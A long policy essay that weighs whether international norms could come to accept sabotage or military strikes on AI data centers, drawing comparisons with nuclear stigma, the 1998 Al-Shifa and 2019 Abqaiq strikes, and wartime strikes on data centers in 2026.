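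Other scholars think she overstates the moral part. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition of non-use, which leaders uphold because they worry about their reputation and setting a precedent. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in a 2017 study that about six in ten Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. So the taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials.

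The stigma against trying to build nuclear weapons developed later than the taboo Tannenwald describes against using them, and it is more relevant to the comparison with AI. In 1962, about two thirds of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons, and Sweden was openly debating whether to build its own. In a 1996 article on why states build nuclear weapons, Sagan compared France, which gained prestige from its first test in 1960, with Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s partly to avoid being grouped with outcast states.

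Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing grew. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made it normal for most countries to renounce the bomb. India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

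Civil nuclear power escaped the stigma attached to weapons programs. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls the peaceful use of nuclear energy an "inalienable right". Diplomats could condemn bombs and still sell reactors because they had a rough physical way to tell the two apart. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, which makes the distinction less clear, but inspectors can measure the enrichment level, and a government that goes far above what its reactors need is expected to explain why.

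### An openly promoted business

More than a billion people use AI products built on frontier models. Pension savers own shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Governments tax the profits, buy the software and compete to attract the data centers.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. It modeled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and meant the comparison favorably. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

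Many Americans object to data centers. Fortune (2026) described a revolt against them and the power plants that supply them, and also reported a retired general's argument that data centers are critical to national security. But someone who opposes a data center because of electricity bills or noise would probably oppose a warehouse for similar reasons. Such objections are very different from the belief that nobody anywhere should train an AI model.

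In the test case, C's company may well have announced the training run to its investors. The governments of the thirty customers' states would find it hard to call the run an outrage against humanity when A's bombing of the campus had just taken their own tax offices offline.

### Looking for AI's weapons-grade uranium

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, writes in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that nuclear weapons require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities already have. A single training run can produce both a popular coding assistant and the capability that another state fears. MIRI points out that a model trained to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next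 model will be at finding security holes, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better tools. Even an honest company may therefore be unable to tell an inspector at the start of a run whether the result will be dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose forbidding fully automated AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems would design its successors with minimal human oversight. They distinguish this from today's research, where AI assists people. They think disrupting a fully automated project "would clearly be warranted", and that even allies would be alarmed by the project, because they too would suffer if the developer lost control. They consider "AGI" too vacuous a threshold to deter anyone.

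Automating AI research is probably the best candidate for a line that could carry a stigma. People can decide to stop doing it, and the danger is fairly easy to explain to a minister. But MIRI expects automation to arrive gradually, with AI speeding up researchers a little more each year, so there might never be a day when a company clearly crossed the line. Rivals might also have little time to respond. David Abecassis, also of MIRI, worries that the process could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Their essay also says that most frontier companies are planning to automate their research, which suggests that the stigma does not exist yet.

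MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. These are easier to monitor because satellites can see large buildings and there are few chip factories. But this line would forbid the industry itself, which would be like attaching the stigma of nuclear weapons to uranium mining. Every large cloud company would be in violation as soon as it opened a data center campus.

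Another approach is to extend an existing stigma to AI work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include expert-level virology among the "critical capabilities" that worry them, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans germs and toxins held in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. Much therefore depends on purpose, since a vaccine laboratory may hold materials that a weapons laboratory may not. A company that trained a model specifically to design plagues would share the stigma of germ warfare, but one whose general model turned out to be good at virology would have a peaceful explanation, which in most cases would be true.

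### Will norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast that norms will come to accept sabotage depends on several steps, and each can fail separately.

Hendrycks and Khoja start from the MAIM premise that sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance, and add that rivals could not trust promises of restraint. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They conclude that the bid for dominance is itself coercive, and so a possible act of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, casts some doubt on the MAIM premise. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would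 still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. The objection only partly applies, since superintelligence would be much more powerful than AGI. But officials would have to judge a rival's project before anyone knew which of the two it would produce.

The next step in the argument is that governments will understand the danger. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have the foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American security analysts already know the argument, that Chinese analysts presumably do too, and that spies and cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. This is convincing about espionage and cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would order an air raid. A government that understands the danger may instead decide to develop the technology first, as the commissioners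 in Washington advised.

The argument depends most on the claim that "geopolitical norms adapt to strategic realities". The example given is mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other by threatening annihilation, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The example shows that people can get used to almost anything, but they got used to a threat to retaliate, not to preventive strikes. Governments still argue about preventive strikes on nuclear programs eight decades after Hiroshima. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and Washington sounded out Moscow about joint action, but nobody attacked. And if Tannenwald is right, norms sometimes move against what strategists want. Dulles thought the atomic bomb was a useful weapon, but the taboo against using it prevailed.

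Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will shift toward greater vigilance about building superintelligence and also toward accepting sabotage. The first shift could happen without the second. Most governments came to think that new countries should not build nuclear weapons, but many of them still condemned Israel for bombing Osirak. Accepting sabotage would also expose the data centers of whoever is ahead. The United States has the most to lose from such a norm, so it would probably resist a general version and ask for an exception for itself.

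Another problem is that a stigma on AI work may form too slowly. The stigma on nuclear weapons programs took more than twenty years to form, even after the destruction of two cities and a good deal of fallout. A comparable AI disaster might speed up the process, but a strike meant to prevent the disaster would have to come first. Wartime attacks on data centers, such as the Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian sites described in *Data Centers Are War Targets Now* (Gault, 2026), don't test the forecast. Volodymyr Zelenskyy justified those strikes as a "symmetrical response" to Russian aggression, not as a way to stop dangerous AI.

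### From a magazine column to a think tank

In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on rogue data centers and said countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of his proposed AI moratorium. People laughed at a White House briefing that week when a reporter raised his warning of human extinction.

On 27 August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS has long advised the American government on defense, and one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. In the summary, Stokes recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI program. He also recommends talks with China.

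Later in the report, Stokes writes more bluntly that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," a passage quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. He ranks the options much as the MAIM paper does. In his view, cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation because states already half accept them as normal practice short of war, the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports. Missiles and bombs are the final option and "the most dangerous", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other, but he includes preventive strikes, before China has AGI, among the measures to consider. At an online event in September, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security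 Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, replied that bombing Chinese data centers over what they might do in future "would be the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself. The Chinese state newspaper's reply, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be next once governments started calling such things strategic threats. It also complained that mainstream American media had largely ignored the report. (An entry in the OECD's database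 of AI incidents describes the proposal as "widely criticized", but an AI system wrote the entry, so it is poor evidence of how wide the criticism was.)

Iranian diplomats have spent two decades denying that Iran wants a bomb, but the Global Times did not bother to deny that China wants AGI. Hartung didn't suggest that pursuing AGI would be shameful either. Stokes himself doubts that AGI guides China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

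Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably claim some support from all this. In three years, bombing data centers went from an idea in a magazine column that made reporters laugh to a contingency that an established think tank wants officials to rehearse. But so far the change has mainly been in what some American strategists will discuss doing to China, and a norm would require those strategists to accept the same reasoning from Beijing.

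### Calls to slow down

Other events of 2026 suggest that unrestrained AI development is losing some legitimacy. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. The American and Chinese leaders had already discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which led to the dialogue agreed in September. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, and the Associated Press reported that Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

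Amodei objects to the speed of AI development, but his company continues to train and sell models. His proposals treat AI as a legitimate business that needs supervision, much as governments treat banks or airlines. This falls short of stigma but could lead to it. If the leading countries all promised to slow down and C's company secretly raced ahead, other governments would see that as cheating, and A would win sympathy more easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed attitudes to bomb programs in a similar way, because pursuing a bomb had been a national ambition and now meant breaking a promise for every country that joined.

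The public is more willing than governments to restrict AI development. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, nearly two thirds of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Only 5 percent wanted development to go as fast as possible. There seems to be no published poll on whether people would support bombing a data center to stop AI development. The nearest comparison is a CNN poll from June 2025, in which 56 percent of Americans disapproved of U.S. strikes on Iran, even though Iran's nuclear program carried a stigma that AI lacks. Support for bombing the company behind a popular chatbot would presumably be lower, though that would depend heavily on whose company it was.

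## Strikes on industrial plants outside the nuclear field: Al-Shifa in 1998 and Abqaiq in 2019

Strikes on ordinary industry may in some ways be a better guide than strikes on nuclear sites to how governments would react to a bombed data center. Unlike most factories, Iraq's reactor and Iran's enrichment plants were diplomatic issues long before anyone bombed them. In 1998 the United States destroyed a privately owned medicine factory in Sudan because it suspected a link to nerve gas. In 2019 drones and missiles briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil production, and for a few days it was unclear how long the world's largest oil exporter would need to recover.

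### A medicine factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998, Osama bin Laden's al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people, including twelve Americans. On 20 August, the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The strike on the factory killed a guard. By most accounts, the factory employed over 300 people and made at least half of Sudan's medicines, including treatments for malaria and tuberculosis.

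The United States reported the strikes to the Security Council the same day. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998), Ambassador Bill Richardson invoked Article 51 and described the strikes as a response to "a series of armed attacks" on American embassies and nationals. He wrote that bin Laden's organization was preparing more attacks and that Sudan had ignored repeated requests to stop cooperating with it. He called the target in Sudan "a facility being used to produce chemical weapons" and did not mention its name, owner or medicines.

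In the test case, A has suffered nothing like the embassy bombings. But the bombings could justify destroying Al-Shifa only if the factory was connected to the bombers. Without that link, the strike was a preventive attack on a company in a country that had not attacked the United States. To justify it, the United States therefore needed evidence of both nerve gas and a connection with bin Laden.

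### The soil sample and the missing owner

The evidence linking Al-Shifa to nerve gas was a bag of soil that a CIA operative had collected just outside the factory. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical that forms near the end of one process for making the nerve agent VX. The CIA said that EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported that a spokesperson for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty against such weapons, disagreed.

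The factory's owner, the Sudanese businessman Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, which probably lasts for years in the ground. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 percent after five days. American officials reportedly had their sample analyzed a month after collection. On those figures, it should have contained hardly any EMPTA by then unless there had been a great deal to begin with. Idris paid for the tests, and his samples came from a site that missiles had already wrecked, so the results don't prove that the CIA was wrong. Independent testing of the American sample might have settled the matter, but the American government never allowed it.

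The link to bin Laden was weaker. On the day of the strike, the defense secretary said that bin Laden had a financial interest in the factory. Three days later, Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, spoke of "key financial help". Both statements appear in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (Griffith, 2010), an appeal ruling in one of the owner's failed lawsuits. An American fact sheet, reproduced by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, described the site as controlled by the Sudanese government, though American officials did not know who owned it.

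That admission comes from the government's own files. In April 2000 Clinton read that the CIA had disciplined staff for mistakenly targeting the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and he asked whether it had picked the wrong target in Sudan as well. Two of his security officials, Clarke and McCarthy (2000), drafted a reply for Berger to send him, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*. They wrote that nobody had known at the time of the bombing that Idris now owned the factory. They also explained that analysts had connected it with bin Laden through his donations to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which ran the country's chemical weapons work. Analysts inferred that the factory was part of the corporation from the soil sample, the corporation's weapons work and bin Laden's donations. This reasoning was close to circular and depended mostly on the soil sample.

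A defector who had managed bin Laden's money also said that bin Laden had invested in the factory, and its general manager lived in a house that bin Laden had once occupied. Later informants called Idris a front man for bin Laden, though a few denied any link between them. The reply called all this evidence "incomplete, but persuasive". But according to the 9/11 Commission, its coauthor Mary McCarthy had warned Berger before the strike that the link was "rather uncertain" and that the government needed much better intelligence on the factory. Berger recalled worrying about what would happen if the United States spared Al-Shifa and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

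The case for the Al-Shifa strike did not get stronger with time. Even two former members of Clinton's security staff who defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in December 2001 conceded that the CIA had known the factory made medicines and that cabinet officials were never told. The intelligence showed only that EMPTA was present, which was less than Richardson had told the Security Council. The Treasury froze Idris's assets but later released them. Officials said it did so because defending the freeze in court would have exposed intelligence sources.

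The United States may also have hit the wrong building. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that UN weapons inspectors had suspected a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. In 2001, an al-Qaeda defector testified about chemical weapons work in a district a few miles from Al-Shifa. Clinton's former staff thought both sites were probably involved. Clinton, Berger and others stood by the decision when the 9/11 Commission interviewed them, but the Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

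### Sudan asks for inspectors

Sudan mainly wanted the Security Council to send experts to test the soil, examine the machines and read the company's records. Four days after the strike, the Arab League adopted a resolution that condemned it as aggression and backed Sudan's request. The Arab group forwarded the resolution to the Council (Al-Saeid, 1998, *Lettre datée du 24 août 1998*). The Non-Aligned Movement and the Organization of African Unity also supported a mission, and Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton to accept a UN inspection. In September the Arab states circulated a draft resolution that asked only for the mission. According to the United Nations (1998) summary of his speech to the General Assembly, Sudan's foreign minister stressed that the draft did not even condemn the United States, which he accused of acting as "adversary, jury and judge".

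Washington refused, and Peter Burleigh, an American ambassador to the UN, said he saw no purpose in a fact-finding study because the evidence was credible (IPS, *Sudan, Afghanistan Struggle for Response to Attacks*, 1998). In late September, the Council's president announced only that consultations would continue (Mail & Guardian, *UN discusses US bombing of Sudanese factory*, 1998). That December, Sudan circulated an American researcher's study of the evidence at the UN (Sudan's Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, 1998). Sudan was still asking for an inquiry seven years after the strike, according to a statement quoted in the Sudan Tribune (*Sudan reiterate call for UN inquiry on 1998 US missile attack*, 2005).

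The American veto explains why the Council did nothing, but Washington also faced little pressure to give way. Britain and France supported the strikes, IPS reported, and Sudan's friends were lukewarm in its defense. Egypt suspected Khartoum of having tried to assassinate its president in 1995, and several of Sudan's neighbors were backing rebels against its government. The embassy bombings had also won the United States a lot of sympathy. Pakistan complained that the strikes could encourage other countries to attack their neighbors "on flimsy or unsubstantiated pretexts", but it had its own grievance, since it said one of the missiles had landed on its territory.

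No government imposed sanctions on the United States, and Sudan received no compensation. Its foreign minister complained that Washington had spent $17 million on missiles and then offered $25,000 to Sudanese flood victims. The U.S. government did lose credibility at home. Journalists walked through the ruins and found medicine, and Clinton's critics accused him of bombing Sudan to distract attention from a sex scandal. The 9/11 Commission thought that the poor evidence on Al-Shifa, along with the scandal and the failure to kill bin Laden, probably affected later decisions about using force against him, although Berger denied feeling constrained.

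### A claim that nobody can check

Al-Shifa resembles the campus in the test case more closely than any reactor does. It was a private business with many innocent customers, and the United States' evidence of a hidden purpose came from spies. Sudan had no inspection record to cite because it did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1999. Inspectors testified about Osirak before the Security Council voted, but Sudan could only offer to admit inspectors after the strike, and the United States was able to keep them out.

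The United States had sensible reasons for secrecy. Clinton's former staff argued that publicizing the soil sample endangered the man who had collected it and alerted chemical weapons makers everywhere to guard their soil. When officials released some details anyway, reporters found fault with each one. If A's evidence came from a spy inside C's company or from a hacked server, A would likewise have to choose between protecting the source and asking to be trusted, or revealing the source, which might still fail to persuade people.

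A neutral team would probably learn less from B's ruined campus than it could have learned in Khartoum, because chemicals can stay in the ground for years, but a burned chip holds no record of what a half-trained model would have been able to do. C's company could publish its own test results or a surviving copy of the model. Critics would treat these as evidence from an interested party, as they did Idris's soil tests.

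If B and C are ordinary states with allies and diplomatic influence, they would have a big advantage over Sudan, which could not get a Council decision based on the doubts about the factory, partly because few governments wanted to help it. The home states of thirty customers, whose own services had been damaged, would be harder to satisfy with "credible information".

### Half of Saudi Arabia's oil

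Al-Shifa was very important to Sudanese patients but mattered very little to the world economy. The plant at Abqaiq, in eastern Saudi Arabia, matters far more to the world economy because it prepares most of the country's crude oil for export. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the plant and the oil field at Khurais.

The Abqaiq attack took 5.7 million barrels a day off the market, about half of Saudi production and 5 percent of world supply. When trading resumed, Brent crude, the international benchmark, jumped by almost 20 percent before closing about 15 percent higher, near $69 a barrel. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, restored half of the lost production within three days. By the end of the month, output had largely recovered and the price was back to around $60.

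The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen that Saudi Arabia had been fighting since 2015, said they had sent ten drones. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, blamed Iran within hours. Saudi officials displayed the remains of drones and cruise missiles and said they had come from the north, whereas Yemen lies to the south. The officials said Iran had sponsored the attack but did not say where it was launched from. On 23 September the leaders of Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that Iran was responsible and that there was "no other plausible explanation". Iran denied it, and Russia and China warned against hasty conclusions.

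Saudi Arabia asked for international investigators, as Sudan had, but unlike Sudan it got them. In January 2020 the UN's panel of experts on Yemen reported that the Houthis had not launched the attack, since the weapons lacked the range to reach their targets from Houthi territory and had approached from a different direction. The Secretary-General's staff, who were monitoring limits on Iranian arms exports, could not confirm in December 2019 that the weapons were Iranian, but by June 2020 they had concluded that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin and the drones at least partly Iranian. None of these investigators established who had fired the weapons. The missiles' origin was good evidence against Iran, but Iran had also supplied several armed groups in the region.

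The Security Council adopted no resolution on the Abqaiq attack, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran. Donald Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded", then placed new sanctions on Iran's central bank and approved about 3,000 more troops for Saudi Arabia. American officials later told reporters about a secret cyber operation against Iran.

### Doubt or restraint?

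Abqaiq may show that states will condemn an attack on a vital economic site but won't fight over it. If so, A could expect angry speeches and perhaps sanctions after destroying B's campus. But the outcome may instead be explained by doubts about who carried out the attack and Trump's reluctance to start a war. In that case, we can infer little from Abqaiq about how much a site's economic importance affects the response.

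Doubts about who was responsible can't explain why there was no armed reply, because the governments most likely to strike back were also the most certain. Washington had also held back three months earlier, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and openly said so. Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that they would have killed about 150 people and been disproportionate. In January 2020, after a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, the United States killed Iran's most prominent general, Qassem Soleimani. American deaths seem to have mattered more to Trump than lost oil did. He said of Abqaiq, "That was an attack on Saudi Arabia, and that wasn't an attack on us."

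Saudi Arabia had its own reasons for caution. The attack had shown that its air defenses could not protect its most important plant, and Iran could have hit more oil facilities or the desalination plants that supply much of the country's drinking water. Saudi Arabia later chose to negotiate with Iran, and the two countries restored diplomatic relations in 2023.

Doubt about who carried out the attack better explains the Council's failure to act. Many governments condemned the attack without naming an attacker, which did not harm their relations with Iran. In March 2026, the Council condemned Iran for openly striking its Gulf neighbors. Those strikes were also far more numerous and killed people, so attribution wasn't the only difference, but the comparison suggests that certainty about the attacker makes a formal condemnation easier, while the decision to use force depends more on casualties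 and the fear of escalation.

In the test case there would be no such doubt about A, which should help B get the strike condemned, at least if neither A nor a friendly state can veto the condemnation. That certainty would do much less to persuade C to go to war, particularly if the strike came at night and killed few people.

### Barrels and data

Aramco was wholly state-owned when Abqaiq was attacked, and even after its share sale that December, investors held only 1.5 percent. Saudi Arabia was the host state, the home state and the owner, so it could decide alone to let the matter rest. In the test case, B might prefer to calm things down while C demands retaliation, and D would be concerned about its fund's money.

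Oil is also unusually easy to replace. A refinery can often use another country's crude, and Aramco kept its customers supplied from storage while it made repairs. Most rich importing countries must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Trump authorized a release from the American reserve, but the market recovered without it.

Some computing is replaceable in this way. A company that rents ordinary servers in B can move to another provider if it has kept copies of its data and the provider has spare capacity. But a hospital can't use another hospital's patient records, and there is no strategic reserve of half-trained frontier models. After Abqaiq, nearly every oil importer paid slightly more for a couple of weeks. After a strike on the campus, some of the thirty customers' states might lose services they badly needed, while others with good backups might barely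 be affected.

The speed of repair may matter as much. By the time the UN panel cleared the Houthis of launching the attack, Saudi oil had been flowing normally for about three months, so there was little reason left for anger. C's company would need far longer to replace a gigawatt of chips and buildings, while its government watched competitors move ahead.

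## Strikes on commercial data centers in 2026 and how states reacted

Since March 2026, Iran, the United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine have all struck data centers during their wars. These strikes are closer comparisons than the attacks on a medicine factory and an oil plant. Companies owned most of the data centers, and banks, shops and taxi firms depended on them, sometimes in several countries.

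### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes fires, power cuts and further damage during firefighting. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently when a drone hit something nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was targeting the site. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) says the strikes were believed to be the first direct military attack on an American hyperscaler, one of the few companies that sell cloud computing on a global scale.

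People in the UAE could not open banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon told customers to copy their data to other regions. Its UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March. On 15 September Amazon announced that it still could not restore access to customers' data in the two affected regions, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr's *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* (2026), which relies on a report in *Time*. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* reports that the company had concluded that some customers' data were permanently lost. Cloud companies guard against accidents by keeping copies in several buildings, but this helps much less if drones hit two of the buildings on the same day.

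Iran's explanation changed over time. At first, state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In early March, Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Guards, published a list of 29 offices, data centers and research centers belonging to seven American companies in Qatar, Israel, the UAE and Bahrain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted six IBM sites on the list, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, according to *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên.

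Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that Iran this time specifically claimed the company supplied cloud services to American military intelligence. Satellite images confirmed damage at two Amazon sites, in Zallaq and Askar.

American and Israeli forces also hit data centers in Iran, though the number is uncertain. Moffet and Travers report that at least two were hit in Tehran on 5 March, while iDNES.cz reports that American forces fired on one. The Jerusalem Post reported on 11 March that a strike had hit the Tehran data center of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank. Thanh Niên adds that other financial firms lost services.

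### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

In September Russia began a series of attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites. On the 23rd it destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Only about one in twenty customers was affected, because MiroHost had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (*Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, Interfax-Ukraine's translation of a *Scientific American* article, 2026). A Russian strike the same day cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026).

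The Russian Defense Ministry gave a military reason for almost every target. The Russian technology site CNews repeats several of these reasons in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), all based only on the ministry's word. According to the ministry, the company New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defense ministry, United DC carried the intelligence services' international communications, and a data center of the commercial bank UkrSibbank stored intelligence for the army. The Russian ministry also said that a data center in Dnipro, which Russian drones hit in the night before 2 December, helped the army process satellite images.

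Ukraine retaliated with strikes on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business, and trains its own AI models. On the night of 7 to 8 October, drones set fire to its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, which reportedly houses two of the company's three AI training supercomputers. Connectivity to Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal that day, as Antoniuk reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). On 9 October, drones knocked out several modules of a second center, in Kaluga. On 11 October, they shut down a third, in Vladimir, which houses the company's other AI training supercomputer. Yandex did not disclose whether any of the three supercomputers had survived.

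The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). The campus in the test case has almost nine times that capacity.

On 14 October drones reached the data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at Balakovo on the Volga. The site is next to a nuclear power plant and is due to host Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre* (2026). A Sberbank executive said everything was running normally, but *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, lists problems with the bank's GigaChat model. Drones also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Reports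 put the number of Russian sites struck that month at five or six.

The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites estimates that the damaged sites held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers. Services that failed or faltered included payments, a St. Petersburg airport's website and the glucose monitoring that some people with diabetes rely on. One user complained that he couldn't buy food because all his money was in a Yandex account. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) reports that a month later Yandex had recovered 97.16 percent of the affected customer data and had given up on the rest. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools beforehand reported no losses.

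### Was AI the target?

Yandex's three damaged centers contained all of its AI supercomputers, so the strikes could be seen as the first attempt to stop a rival's AI program by bombing it. The headline of a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026), suggests this reading. Rivera (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* that Kyiv described the strikes as an effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure and make the war more expensive.

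Zelenskyy, however, presented the strikes simply as retaliation. In an article carried by the Armenian site Mitk (2026), an unnamed senior official who knew about the operation said that Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that Ukraine could respond in kind. The intended target in Sasovo is also unclear, because Yandex's data center there occupies part of the grounds of a machine-tool plant that serves arms makers. Meduza could not tell on the first day which of the two Ukraine had meant to hit.

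Zelenskyy did not claim that Yandex was about to build something that would threaten Ukraine's survival, and Russian models were up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders. The benefit he later mentioned was that social media had become less hateful because fewer Russian bots were working. Damaging Russian AI may well have been a welcome side effect, or even part of the plan. Iran and Russia objected to work they said the data centers were already doing for enemy forces.

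So the official justifications differ from the one A would need. All five attackers were also already at war, or treated themselves as at war. Such a government has to justify the war once and then defend its choice of targets under humanitarian law. A would have to justify using force at all, and no government had to respond to such a justification in 2026.

### How governments responded

The Security Council's only clear verdict covers the data centers in the Gulf indirectly. Resolution 2817, adopted ten days after the strikes on Amazon's data centers, condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbors and Jordan. The United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia voted for it. Bahrain, one of the countries with a damaged Amazon site, was also a Council member. But Iran had fired hundreds of drones and missiles, so governments were objecting to far more than the damage to data centers.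 The vote shows that they will condemn a campaign in which data centers are among the targets, but not whether they would have condemned the loss of two Amazon buildings by itself.

The UN Security Council did not condemn the American and Israeli attacks, which included the bombing of Tehran's data centers. It could hardly condemn Russian or Ukrainian strikes either, since Russia can veto criticism of its own strikes and Britain or France can veto criticism of Ukraine's.

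The harshest responses were military. Moffet and Travers describe the bombing of the Tehran data centers as a response to the strikes on Amazon's data centers. If they are right, Amazon's home state, the United States, retaliated with its ally Israel, rather than the countries where those data centers stood. But American and Israeli aircraft had already been bombing Iran for five days and might have hit the Tehran data centers anyway. Ukraine's case is much clearer, because Zelenskyy said he was answering attacks of the same kind. These cases should worry an attacker who expects only verbal condemnation, particularly one with large data centers of its own.

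The other common response was to protect the remaining infrastructure. The UAE redesigned its AI campus, and Ukraine started moving digital infrastructure underground. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, called the strikes on Yandex "unprecedented" and said he was working with the Defense Ministry on security for the sites.

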